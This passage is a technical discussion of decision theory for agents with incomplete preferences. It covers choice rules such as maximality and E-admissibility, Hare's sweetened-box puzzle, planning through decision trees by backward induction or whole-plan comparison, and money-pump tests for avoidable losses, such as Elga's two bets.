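A ranking with gaps does not determine what the agent may choose. Suppose Kay can also divide the summer between the beach and a painting course. This option, C, has the scores (7, 7). It has a gap with both A and B, and some of the rules below allow her to choose it while others do not.

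| Rule | A (10, 5) | A− (9, 4) | B (5, 10) | C (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality: nothing available is strictly preferred | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| E-admissibility: best on some weighting of the scores | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Strong maximality | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Highest worst score | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

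**Maximality** excludes only A−, since A is better on both scores. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, find it very plausible that rationality requires choosing a maximal option when the agent knows the outcomes. The rule uses only pairwise comparisons and excludes an option only when the agent prefers another, but it may leave many options open.

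**E-admissibility**, which Isaac Levi proposed for sets of probabilities, allows an option only if it has the highest expected value for some member of the set. If the first score has weight w and the second 1 − w, A is worth 5 + 5w, B is worth 10 − 5w and C is worth 7. The better of A and B is worth at least 7.5, their shared value when w is one half, so C falls at least half a point short for every w and is not allowed.

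The rule does not reduce to pairwise comparisons. C is better than A when w is below 0.4 and better than B when w is above 0.6, so it is acceptable against either one alone. The rule excludes C only when both A and B are available. A coin toss between A and B shows why. Its expected scores are (7.5, 7.5), so Kay prefers it to C. If she can toss a coin, maximality excludes C as well.

The choice of U matters here. If the divided summer scored (8, 8) instead, it would still not be the best option on either score alone, but it would be the best when both have equal weight. A designer who stores only the two scores would exclude it, and one who also includes their averages would allow it, although both sets represent the same preferences. Including the averages is the safer default, since an option that is best on a reasonable compromise between the scores should not be excluded because of how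 someone stored them.

Whether it is reasonable to exclude C depends on what the set of weightings represents. If one weighting is correct and Kay has not yet worked out which, choosing C is a mistake, because every weighting ranks some other option above it. If no weighting is correct, it is a weaker objection to C that none of them ranks it first. Maximality then has the advantage of letting Kay choose a compromise when she prefers neither alternative to it.

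**Strong maximality**, which Richard Bradley proposed, matters when preferences may violate transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to A− and is indifferent between A− and D, but has a gap between A and D. Maximality allows D. Strong maximality excludes it, because D is tied with an option worse than A. A unanimity ranking is transitive, so A ≻ A− and A− ∼ D imply A ≻ D, and the gap cannot arise. For the agents discussed here, strong maximality therefore excludes the same options as maximality in a single choice, though its dynamic version is useful in longer trees.

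**Maximising the worst expected value** selects C alone, because its worst score is 7, while A and B can each score as low as 5. The rule is attractive when the agent needs a guarantee, and it almost always gives a definite answer. But with a set of utilities, the answer depends on how each utility is scaled. Multiplying the second score by ten changes none of Kay's preferences, but the worst scores become 10 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C, so the rule now selects A.

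This problem disappears in Bewley's model, where every probability in the set applies to the same utility function. Nau's best and worst prizes also fix a common scale, although different prizes would fix a different one. Even with a common scale, the rule violates independence when treated as a ranking. On the original scale, A and B tie at 5, so a coin toss between them should also be worth 5, but its worst expected score is 7.5. The rule can also treat two options as tied when one is better on one score and equal on the other, so a designer should remove dominated options first.

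Hill distinguishes two ways an agent can complete its preferences when it must choose despite a gap in its beliefs. It can use only the beliefs it holds with enough confidence for the stakes, like a government that bases climate policy on settled science alone. Or it can use all its beliefs, including those it holds with little confidence, like an entrepreneur who acts on a gut feeling. A designer could use the same distinction to choose a rule, relying on the cautious approach when the stakes are high and on a best guess when they are low.

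### The sweetened box

All of these rules rely on expected values. The main challenge to sets of utilities is a case where comparing expected values yields a definite preference but comparing the outcomes themselves does not.

A fair coin toss determines which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for Kay's six-day holiday and which holds one for the slightly worse painting course. Someone then improves the voucher in one box, by adding a day to the holiday or upgrading the course. Kay knows which box has the improved voucher, but not how the coin landed.

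| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A− (9, 4) | B− (4, 9) |
| Sweetened box | B (5, 10) | A (10, 5) |

The plain box has expected scores of (6.5, 6.5) and the sweetened box (7.5, 7.5), so unanimity requires Kay to prefer the sweetened one. But she has a gap between B and A− if the coin landed heads, and between A and B− if it landed tails, so she knows that she would not prefer the sweetened box if she could look inside.

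Caspar Hare, who introduced the puzzle, gave arguments on both sides but leaned towards the view that the agent must take the sweetened box. Bales and colleagues discuss his preferred theory, prospectism, which is close to E-admissibility and allows an action if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent completion of the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks A above A− and B above B−, so the sweetened box has the higher expected utility on all of them.

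Hare gives two arguments that Kay should take the sweetened box. First, he compares the puzzle with a case in which a single box holds either A− or B−, and Kay can take it with or without the improvement. She should obviously take the improvement. Her chances of each outcome are the same in the puzzle, so if only those chances matter, she should take the sweetened box there too. Second, the improvement gives her a reason to take the sweetened box, and she knows of no reason to take the plain one.

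Bales and colleagues reject both arguments. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if, in every possible state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The plain box satisfies this condition, so Kay may take it. In the single-box case, leaving the improvement behind is worse however the coin landed, and they think this explains why taking it seems obligatory.

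They also point out that the single-box verdict does not depend on the odds. If a die decides the contents, and the box has a one in six chance of holding the holiday, Kay should still take the improvement. In the two-box case, prospectism allows either box if the odds are this uneven. They say prospectism requires the sweetened box only when the odds are perfectly balanced, but in Kay's case it does so over a range of odds. If the sweetened box holds the holiday with probability q, its expected scores are (5 + 5q, 10 − 5q), against (9 − 5q, 4 + 5q) for the plain box. The sweetened box is at least as good on both scores whenever q is between 0.4 and 0.6. This range becomes very narrow if the improvement is tiny compared with the difference between the holiday and the course.

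Bales and colleagues challenge Hare's argument from reasons with an example in which a charity offers vouchers for a suit shop or a casual clothes shop.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | Casual-shop voucher, $1 |
| Left box | Casual-shop voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

The recipient strongly prefers the casual voucher together with a suit to anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. The left box is clearly the better choice, because only it offers a chance of that combination. Yet counting the items separately would make the right box obligatory, because both boxes give the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box adds a dollar. The example shows that one cannot always divide an outcome into parts and count the reasons one by one. It does not defeat the expected-score argument for the sweetened box, because the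 charity's boxes differ in their chances of the complete outcomes.

### The case from swapping heads and tails

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, use stochastic dominance to defend the sweetened box. This principle requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes she prefers. They first argue against the view that Kay may adopt the attitude she would have with full information.

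Suppose one ticket gives A on heads and A− on tails, and another gives A− on heads and A on tails. Kay should be indifferent between the tickets, even though she knows she will prefer one of them once she learns how the coin landed. So she cannot always adopt the attitudes of her informed self. Someone who wants her to defer to her informed self's lack of preference must explain why that attitude is special.

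Francis and Gustafsson also consider a stronger principle, on which one gamble is better than another if its outcome is better in some states and not worse in any. Three equally likely states are enough to produce a cycle:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | A− |
| Gamble 2 | A− | A | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A− | A |

Gamble 1 has a better outcome than gamble 2 in the first state, and there is a preferential gap between their outcomes in the other states. Gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the same way, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. This is also a problem for the stronger version of Competitiveness that Bales and colleagues find attractive, which requires the agent to choose a competitive action when some alternatives are not competitive. In pairwise choices, the agent must then choose gamble 1 over gamble 2, gamble 2 over gamble 3, and gamble 3 over gamble 1. The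 weaker version avoids this result because it permits competitive actions without requiring them.

To argue against the weaker version, Francis and Gustafsson ask when an agent should care which outcome goes with heads and which with tails. Call an agent swap-indifferent between X and Y if it is indifferent between "X on heads, Y on tails" and "Y on heads, X on tails". They assume that an agent is swap-indifferent whenever X is at least as good as Y in every respect it cares about. They also assume transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets the agent ignore states where two gambles give the same outcome. From the last two assumptions, they prove that swap-indifference is transitive:

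| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | X | Z | Y |
| G2 | Y | Z | X |
| G3 | Z | Y | X |
| G4 | Z | X | Y |

1. Suppose the agent is swap-indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z.
2. G1 and G2 agree in state 2 and swap X and Y elsewhere, so the agent is indifferent between them.
3. G2 and G3 agree in state 3 and swap Y and Z, so the agent is indifferent between them too. The same goes for G3 and G4, which agree in state 1 and swap X and Y.
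4. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between G1 and G4. These agree in state 3 and swap X and Z elsewhere, so the agent is swap-indifferent between X and Z.

Now let Y be a summer spent ill in bed, which is worse in every respect than both the six-day holiday and the slightly worse course. Kay is swap-indifferent between the holiday and the illness, and between the illness and the course, so she is also swap-indifferent between the holiday and the course. She therefore likes the plain box exactly as much as the same box with its contents reversed, which holds B− on heads and A− on tails. The sweetened box holds B on heads and A on tails, so it is better than the reversed box however the coin lands. By transitivity, she must prefer the sweetened box to the original plain box.

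Anyone who allows her to take the plain box has to reject one of the assumptions. Denying swap-indifference for a pair that is easy to rank would mean caring whether the better outcome comes with heads or with tails, which is hard to defend. Transitivity is more open to doubt, and Francis and Gustafsson admit that it may be less compelling if gaps are rational. But every unanimity ranking described here is transitive, so a designer who uses one has already accepted that assumption.

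### Preferring a gamble to which no prize is preferred

Option C raises a different difficulty. Kay prefers a coin toss between A and B to C, even though she prefers neither A nor B to C.

Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, uses an example to make it seem strange to prefer a gamble without preferring any of its possible outcomes to what one already has. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. A coin toss will either give her four matchsticks and take two marbles, or give her four marbles and take two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would gladly accept for free. But she does not prefer either possible trade to what she already has. She has no special liking for gambling, so Lederman asks what could explain a preference for the coin toss.

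Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance rules out such preferences. It says that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. One could keep the principle by denying that Mira should value the game at its average. But Lederman also shows that independence leads to the same preference from a weaker assumption, that Mira values a gamble at its average when only one kind of object is at stake. The pair (4, −2) stands for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

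1. Mira is indifferent between her present position, (0, 0), and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0). She is also indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and a roll of a four-sided die that gives each of these four outcomes an equal chance.
3. Improve two of the outcomes by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). The die now gives (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) or (4, −4), and she prefers it to (0, 0).
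4. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is worth (4, −2) to her, since only marbles vary. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is worth (−2, 4), since only matchsticks vary.
5. By independence again, the improved die is worth exactly as much to her as an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4), which is the original coin toss. So she prefers the coin toss to (0, 0).

Negative Dominance and independence therefore conflict for anyone with Mira's preferences. Francis and Gustafsson side with independence and answer the demand for an explanation. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a gamble with equal chances of two other packages, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble gives $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the certain package beats its average on both pay and holiday. Someone could reasonably prefer the certain package to the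 gamble for that reason without preferring it to either of the other packages. What the person values about pay and holidays explains the preference, without any preference between complete packages.

This is a good answer if the agent cares about each respect separately and linearly. Lederman worries that averages lose information about how the objects are combined. Mira receives a large gain in one object and a loss in the other, never one marble and one matchstick. If a particular combination matters to an agent, as the suit did in the charity example, its utility functions must apply to complete outcomes instead of separate totals, which the unanimity ranking allows.

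Negative Dominance allows Kay to prefer the sweetened box, because she prefers A, one of its possible outcomes, to A−, a possible outcome of the plain box. The principle therefore does not support taking the plain box. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, contrasts it with a stronger axiom that the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied. Under their axiom, if there is a gap between X and Y and another between V and W, there must also be one between a mixture of X and V and the same mixture of Y and W. This would forbid Kay from preferring the sweetened box.

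Lederman proves that a theory can combine Negative Dominance with stochastic dominance if it weakens independence. This would let Kay take the sweetened box without preferring the coin toss to C. But suppose Mira values single-object gambles at their averages and welcomes improvements. She can then avoid preferring the original toss only if her preferences sometimes change when part of a gamble is replaced with something she likes exactly as much. Seidenfeld's principle of dynamic substitution forbids such changes when the replaced part is a later node in a decision tree.

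## Planning through a decision tree

The rules for a single choice assume that the agent sees all its options at once. In a decision tree, options arise at different times, so the agent also has to decide what to compare. Suppose Kay can either take C, the divided summer that scores (7, 7), or toss a fair coin. If she tosses it, she sees how it lands and then chooses between A (10, 5) and B (5, 10). She can compare plans for the whole tree, or start with the choice after the toss and work backward.

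### Comparing whole plans

The first procedure, which decision theorists call the normal form method, turns the tree into a single choice:

1. List every plan.
2. Work out the prospect of each plan.
3. Apply the choice rule to the whole list at once.
4. Pick one of the plans that the rule allows, and follow it.

Kay has five plans. The column for E-admissibility assumes that the designer has stored every weighting of the two scores.

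| Plan | Expected scores | Maximality | E-admissibility | Highest worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take C | (7, 7) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Toss, always take A | (10, 5) | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Toss, A on heads and B on tails | (7.5, 7.5) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Toss, B on heads and A on tails | (7.5, 7.5) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Toss, always take B | (5, 10) | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |

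Both A and B are available to Kay however the coin lands. A planner who ignored the toss for that reason would compare C only with "always A" and "always B". Kay has a preferential gap between C and each of these plans, so maximality would allow C. But taking A on heads and B on tails gives her an even chance of each, which she prefers to C. A designer who simplifies a tree therefore has to keep the plans that respond to chance events, even when those events don't change the available options.

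### Working backwards past a gap

Ordinary backward induction replaces each of the last choice nodes with the expected utility of its best option, then moves back a step. If two options tie, either can stand in for the node because they have the same value. After Kay's coin toss, nothing can stand in for the choice nodes, because her preferences don't determine which value she should expect. Tossing the coin is worth (10, 5) if A replaces both nodes and (5, 10) if B does.

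*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on how agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid losses, says that backward induction is undefined when there are gaps and instead uses a splitting procedure from Rabinowicz. He stated it for moves that the agent finds equally good, but it extends naturally to gaps. When several moves at a node are acceptable, the agent splits the problem into versions, one for each move. In each version, it assumes that it will make that move if it reaches the node. A plan is feasible if following it would never bring the agent to a node where the planned move is worse than an alternative. The agent then picks a plan that is acceptable among the feasible ones.

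All three of Abraham's plans are feasible, because none requires him to make a move at a point where he would prefer a different one. He then compares the plans and rules out turning back, because he prefers staying at home.

Huntley and Troffaes use the same idea in a backward procedure that works with any choice rule. Instead of a single value, it passes a set of surviving plans from each node to the one before:

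1. At each of the last choice nodes, apply the rule and discard the options it excludes.
2. Move back one layer and list the plans that combine the surviving pieces.
3. Apply the rule to this list and discard the plans it excludes.
4. Repeat until the first node. The plans that remain there are the answer.

In the coin tree, maximality keeps both A and B after heads, and both after tails. These combine into four plans, and maximality keeps all four because none is strictly preferred to another. At the first node, the two mixed plans are strictly preferred to C, so C is ruled out and the answer is the same as before.

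Splitting assumes that an agent keeps to its plan unless it has a positive reason to depart from it. Someone who doubts this has other ways to continue past a gap. Rabinowicz considers treating the acceptable moves as equally likely, in which case the agent can plan only to reach the node and then do one thing or the other. Huntley and Troffaes describe a proposal of Seidenfeld's, which treats the later choice as a chance event about whose probability the agent knows nothing at all. These assumptions lead to different advice:

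| Assumption about a later choice across a gap | Abraham | Kay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will keep to its plan (splitting) | Stay, or set out and go through with it | Toss the coin |
| Each acceptable move is equally likely | Stay or set out, and perhaps turn back | Toss the coin |
| The agent has no idea which move it will make | Stay or set out, and perhaps turn back | Take C or toss the coin |

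With equal odds, setting out is worth (7, 7) to Abraham, the average of A− and B, and he has a preferential gap between this and A. Under complete ignorance, Kay cannot rule out taking A however the coin lands, or B however it lands, so she no longer prefers the toss to C. Only splitting keeps Abraham from ending up with A−, by assuming that he will carry out his plan.

Rabinowicz also discusses a looser standard, on which a plan is feasible if the agent might carry it out. The agent can then reasonably value a plan by what would probably happen if she started it, including any deviations from it. But this makes the plan's value depend on which other options are available. If Kay is equally likely to take A or B after the toss, "always A" is worth (7.5, 7.5), but removing B would change its value to (10, 5).

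### When the two procedures agree

The backward procedure discards pieces of plans before it has seen the whole tree. Huntley and Troffaes prove that it gives the same answer as the whole-plan procedure in every tree if and only if the choice rule meets four conditions:

1. If two options give the same outcomes in every state that is still possible, the rule treats them alike. (The exact condition is slightly weaker.)
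2. An option that the rule excludes from a short list stays excluded when the list grows.
3. Removing excluded options from a list does not change the rule's verdict on the rest.
4. Suppose several plans differ only in what they do after some event. If the rule excludes an option once the event has happened, it also excludes the plan containing that option beforehand.

The second and third conditions together amount to path independence. A rule is path independent if choosing from a whole list gives the same result as dividing the list into groups, choosing from each group, and then choosing among the winners. The fourth condition is a one-directional form of independence. It lets the planner discard a bad piece of a plan early, but it doesn't require every good piece to belong to a good plan.

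*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) examines which rules pass for an agent with one utility function and a closed, convex set of probabilities over finitely many states.

| Rule | Do the two procedures always agree? |
|---|---|
| Maximality | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Yes |
| Interval dominance | No |
| Highest worst expected value | No |

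Maximality meets the second and third conditions because strict preference is transitive. It meets the fourth because the unanimity ranking satisfies independence. E-admissibility meets the conditions because it pools the choices of many expected-utility maximisers, each of whom meets all four. The same reasoning applies to Kay, who has two utility functions and a coin with known odds.

Both positive results require every probability distribution in the set to give every state a probability above zero. Otherwise an agent could plan to do something foolish after an event it considers impossible, since doing so would not lower its expected utility. This problem also arises with a single probability distribution.

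Interval dominance excludes an option only when its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative. Huntley and Troffaes show how it violates the fourth condition. Suppose that if a fair coin lands heads, the agent can choose X, which is worth 1 for certain, or Y, which is worth between 2 and 3. If it lands tails, the agent gets Z, worth between 1 and 3. Once the coin has landed heads, Y excludes X. Before the toss, the plan with X is worth between 1 and 2 and the plan with Y between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the rule allows both plans. Z has the same value in both plans, but interval dominance compares their ranges as if that value could differ between them.

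The rule that maximises the worst expected value can go wrong more seriously. Suppose Kay has a further option after the toss, D, which scores (6, 6). Its worst score is 6, while A and B each have a worst score of 5, so backward induction keeps only D whether the coin lands heads or tails. Tossing the coin is then worth (6, 6), and backward induction selects C. Yet Kay prefers the plan of A on heads and B on tails to C, because that plan scores (7.5, 7.5). Huntley and Troffaes note that backward induction with this rule can select a single plan that is inferior to another available one, as it does here. Comparing whole plans would find the better plan, but applying the rule again after the toss would lead Kay to abandon it for D.

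### Plans that stay acceptable

Besides finding the right plans, a second requirement is that those plans remain acceptable at later nodes. Huntley and Troffaes call the strict form of this requirement subtree perfectness, after a similar idea in Reinhard Selten's game theory. The test compares what the acceptable plans for the whole tree prescribe from a given node onwards with the solution obtained by treating the part of the tree that begins at that node as the whole problem. The two must match exactly at every node that some acceptable plan reaches.

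Abraham fails this test under maximality because turning back is acceptable at the mountain but belongs to no acceptable plan. To pass in every tree, a rule must have a complete and transitive ranking, meet the first condition above, and meet a two-way version of the fourth, so that every option acceptable after an event also belongs to an acceptable plan.

The coin tree passes the test, because all four plans that follow the toss are acceptable in the whole tree. It fails if C's scores are raised to (8, 8), because C then beats both mixed plans but still has a gap with "always A" and "always B". Kay may now take C, or toss the coin and always take A, or toss it and always take B. No list of permitted moves can express this advice, because the list would have to permit both A and B after heads and after tails, which would also permit the mixed plans.

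After the toss, Kay can follow the advice only by remembering what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Subtree perfectness rules out this kind of counterfactual reasoning, and *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) gives this as a philosophical reason for wanting the property. A planner whose rule satisfies subtree perfectness can always replace the list of acceptable plans with a list of acceptable moves at each node.

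With the improved C, Kay still passes the weaker version of the test, as Abraham does, because each acceptable plan continues acceptably at later nodes. Any rule for which the two procedures always agree also passes, but a rule can pass without this agreement because the weaker version does not require the third condition.

The two procedures can give different results when an agent's preferences are intransitive. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a preference gap between X and Z. It can take Z now, or move on to a choice between X and Y. Comparing whole plans under maximality leaves only the plan to move on and take X, since Y loses to X and Z loses to Y. That plan remains acceptable at the second node, where X beats Y. The backward procedure discards Y at the second node and then compares X with Z. It allows both, because Y was the only option that would have excluded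 Z. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* reports a related failure, in which splitting combined with strong maximality does not guarantee that an agent whose preferences may be intransitive avoids dominated plans. A unanimity ranking is transitive and does not have this problem.

For someone who wants subtree perfectness without a complete ranking, Huntley and Troffaes recommend choosing moves node by node, as Seidenfeld proposes. They suggest this makes dominated options easier to avoid, but in Abraham's tree it still allows him to take one, by setting out and then turning back.

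### What each procedure costs

If every path through a tree contains at least n choice nodes, each with two or more options, there are at least 2ⁿ plans. Chance events make the number grow much faster, because a plan can specify a different choice after each outcome. One coin toss followed by a choice between two options gives four plans. Two such rounds give 64, and four give more than a billion.

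The backward procedure helps when it can discard many pieces early. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, a walker decides whether to buy a newspaper with a weather forecast, and then whether to take a waterproof. Taking the waterproof is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry, while leaving it is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The forecast predicts rain with probability 0.6. The chance of rain is 0.7 if the forecast predicts rain and 0.2 if it does not.

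With these exact probabilities, the newspaper is worth buying if it costs less than 1.2. Huntley and Troffaes then allow for error by giving this estimate a weight of 90% and letting the other 10% follow any distribution whatever. The walker now has six plans, and maximality reduces them as follows:

1. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof is better under every probability in the set. After a dry forecast, leaving it is better. Only one of the four plans that include the newspaper survives, which is to follow its advice.
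2. Without the newspaper, there is a gap between taking the waterproof and leaving it, so both plans survive.
3. At the first node, the planner compares the three remaining plans. If the newspaper costs less than 0.58, the walker should buy it. If it costs more than 1.58, the walker should not, and may take the waterproof or leave it. At prices in between, all three plans are acceptable.

In another of the paper's examples, an oil prospector can pay for a test with three possible results before deciding whether to drill. There are ten plans, but the backward procedure never compares more than three at a time. It selects one plan, drilling without testing, although the prospector's probabilities are imprecise. The test could help only if its result led the prospector not to drill, and after the most pessimistic result there is a gap between drilling and not drilling. Even on the probabilities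 most favourable to the test, this benefit is worth about 0.21, while the test costs 1.

Gaps in preference limit the savings. If every final choice is between A and B, the procedure discards nothing there and must carry every combination back to the previous node. Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that storing the surviving plans can become a burden when the set of probabilities is wide. For an agent like Kay, who knows the odds, a planner can save space by keeping one plan for each pair of expected scores, because her rules treat plans with the same scores alike. This reduces the four coin plans to three.

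If the final rule meets all four conditions, the planner can run the backward procedure with any rule that allows at least the same options, then apply the final rule to the plans that remain. Huntley and Troffaes prove that this gives exactly the answer that the final rule would give on the full list. For example, interval dominance fails as a planning rule on its own, but it can screen plans for maximality. It takes less computation because it needs only the highest and lowest expected value of each plan, not a comparison of every pair.

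### Who will carry out the plan?

The whole-plan procedure satisfies Hammond's consequentialism, so drawing the same problem as a different tree cannot change its recommendations. Backward induction is meant to reproduce the whole-plan answer. Huntley and Troffaes suggest that a rule is suspect if the two procedures give different answers under it, but they say it is unclear whether backward induction has any justification beyond practicality.

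The main objection to comparing whole plans is that the agent may not follow the one it picks. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) shows this with an example in which the agent maximises the worst expected value. An urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. A safe option pays 0.5 if the next ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green. A risky option also pays 1 for green, but otherwise lets the agent bet on amber or blue for a prize of 1.

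| Plan | Worst expected value |
|---|---|
| Safe option | 1/2 |
| Risky option, then bet on amber | 1/3 |
| Risky option, then bet on blue | 2/3 |

Betting on blue is the best plan at the start, because blue and green together make up exactly two thirds of the balls. But once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the worst-case chance is one third for amber and zero for blue, so it bets on amber. A sophisticated agent foresees this switch and takes the safe option. An agent that uses maximality avoids the conflict because it has preferential gaps between all three plans at the start and between amber and blue later. It can therefore carry out any of the plans without acting against its preferences.

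Siniscalchi studies consistent planning, in which the agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow and breaks any later tie according to its earlier preferences. He states the tie-breaking assumption as a separate axiom. Building it into the foresight axiom would rule out the preferences in the urn example, under conditions that almost all the standard models satisfy. Keeping the two axioms separate is also useful for agents with incomplete preferences, because correctly predicting its later choices does not by itself commit an agent to following its plan when options are tied or incomparable.

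Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, defends a policy between foresight and resolution, which he calls wise choice. A wise agent uses backward induction, but predicts each later choice from its present preferences conditional on being in that later situation. The rational choice at a node may then depend on earlier actions, missed opportunities or an adopted plan. Unlike a resolute agent, a wise agent does not assume that a sequence of choices has the same solution as a single choice among plans.

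An agent that uses maximality with a transitive ranking will never later prefer to abandon an acceptable plan, but at a gap it won't prefer to continue with it either. Huntley and Troffaes observe that only the agent's resolve then keeps it to the plan, and that one could accept whole-plan solutions only where the agent cannot change its mind, for example because it has instructed others in advance. A designer can meet this condition by having the system store the chosen plan and execute it.

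## Testing an agent for avoidable losses

An agent with preferential gaps may end up with less than it could have had if it decides again at every node instead of executing a stored plan. A tester can look for such losses by arranging offers in a suitable order.

Gustafsson tests agents in trees like the earlier ones, where they know every offer in advance and their preferences stay the same. Otherwise, a loss might show only that the trader knew more. Under his Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational in such trees to pay for something the agent could have kept by turning down every offer.

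Philosophers have built several decision trees to test agents for avoidable losses. These range from trees in which an agent could take a loss to trees in which it must take one even though it is trying to be careful.

### Single souring

Kay holds a voucher for the seven-day holiday, A (10, 5). At the first node, she may keep it or swap it for the painting course, B (5, 10). If she takes the course, she may then swap it for the six-day holiday, A− (9, 4). She has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−, so neither swap goes against her preferences. If she makes both, she has given up a day of holiday for nothing.

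Gustafsson calls this tree the Single-Souring Money Pump. Abraham's journey has the same structure, but nobody profits when he turns back, so an agent can fail this test even when no one is exploiting it.

Kay may take the loss but doesn't have to, so a single run without a loss is weak evidence that she is safe. If she picks at random whenever she has a gap, she ends up with A− in one run out of four, and ten runs in a row without a loss would happen only about 6% of the time. The tree is also a poor way to exploit her, because she may stop at B, in which case the trader has only exchanged a course for a holiday.

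Foresight alone does not remove the loss, since Kay, like Abraham, cannot predict her second choice. She can avoid it with the same precaution that would keep Abraham at home. Gustafsson turns this precaution into a general rule, precautionary backward induction, which forbids choosing a move X over a move Y when two things are true:

- X might lead to an outcome worse than one that Y might lead to.
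- Y cannot lead to an outcome worse than any that X might lead to.

A move "might lead to" an outcome if the agent can reach it from there without choosing irrationally. Under this rule, Kay keeps A.

### Dual souring: the holiday puzzle

The philosopher Brian Hedden devised a puzzle in which this precaution does not help. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* presents it with two boxes, one holding tickets for a safari and the other holding tickets for a scuba-diving trip. The agent puts $50 in one of the boxes on Monday and takes one box on Tuesday. The agent cannot rank the two trips, even when $50 is added to one of them.

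In Kay's version, the boxes hold the six-day holiday and the slightly worse painting course, and on Monday she improves one of them. She knows what each box holds and chooses which one to improve, unlike in the puzzle of the sweetened box.

| Monday | Tuesday: take the holiday | Tuesday: take the course |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the holiday | A (10, 5) | B− (4, 9) |
| Improve the course | A− (9, 4) | B (5, 10) |

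If Kay improves the holiday, she has a gap on Tuesday between A and B−. If she improves the course, she has a gap between B and A−. Either way, she may take the box she did not improve, and so get B− when she could have had B, or A− when she could have had A.

Again, she is permitted but not required to incur the loss, since she can always take the improved box. But precautionary backward induction does not rule out the loss. Improving the holiday might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and improving the course might lead to A−, which is worse than A. Both moves carry the same kind of risk, so the rule forbids neither.

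Bradley describes the trouble partly as a change of attitude. On Monday, the agent prefers to take whichever box gets the money, but on Tuesday this preference has gone. This is not quite right for Kay. Even on Monday, she has no preference between taking the holiday after improving it, which gives A, and taking the course instead, which gives B−. She does prefer improving the course and taking it to improving the holiday and taking the course. Neither day's choice is worse than its alternative, but the two choices together are worse than another pair she could have made.

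Bradley sets out the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- An agent may choose any maximal option.
- Taking the unimproved box on Tuesday is irrational.

Martin Peterson rejects incomplete preferences. Hedden seems to accept that taking the unimproved box is rational, because he thinks what an agent should do depends only on its current mental state. Bradley gives up the claim about maximal options and lets earlier choices help decide between them.

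Peterson also thinks taking the unimproved box is irrational even if the agent did not know on Monday that Tuesday's choice was coming. Bradley doubts that one can demand coherence from someone who does not know what options they will have. This is a good reason for a tester to follow Gustafsson and show the agent the whole tree.

The holiday puzzle is no better than the single-souring tree as a way to exploit Kay. Gustafsson, who calls his version the Dual-Souring Money Pump, points out that the trader might end up merely exchanging one good for another. Such an exchange need not help the trader or harm the agent.

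### Elga's two bets

Gaps can also lead to losses when an agent cares only about money. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes an agent whose evidence about some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is too vague to support an exact probability. The agent's probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80%, and the agent values money linearly. It first decides whether to accept a bet on dry weather, which wins $15 if it does not rain and loses $10 if it does. Immediately afterwards, it decides whether to accept a bet on rain, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. The agent knows that both offers are coming and that its opinion about the weather will not change in between.

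| Plan | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Dry bet only | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Rain bet only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Refuse both bets | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two columns of expected values work like Kay's two scores. Expected value is linear in the probability, so one plan is better than another throughout the range if and only if it is better at both ends.

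If p is the probability of rain, the dry bet is worth 15 − 25p and the rain bet is worth 25p − 10. An agent with a precise probability accepts the dry bet if p is below 0.6 and the rain bet if p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. The agent with the wide range has a gap between accepting and refusing the dry bet. It has the same kind of gap for the rain bet, whether or not it has already accepted the dry one. Maximality therefore allows it to refuse both, although accepting both would have given it $5 whatever the weather.

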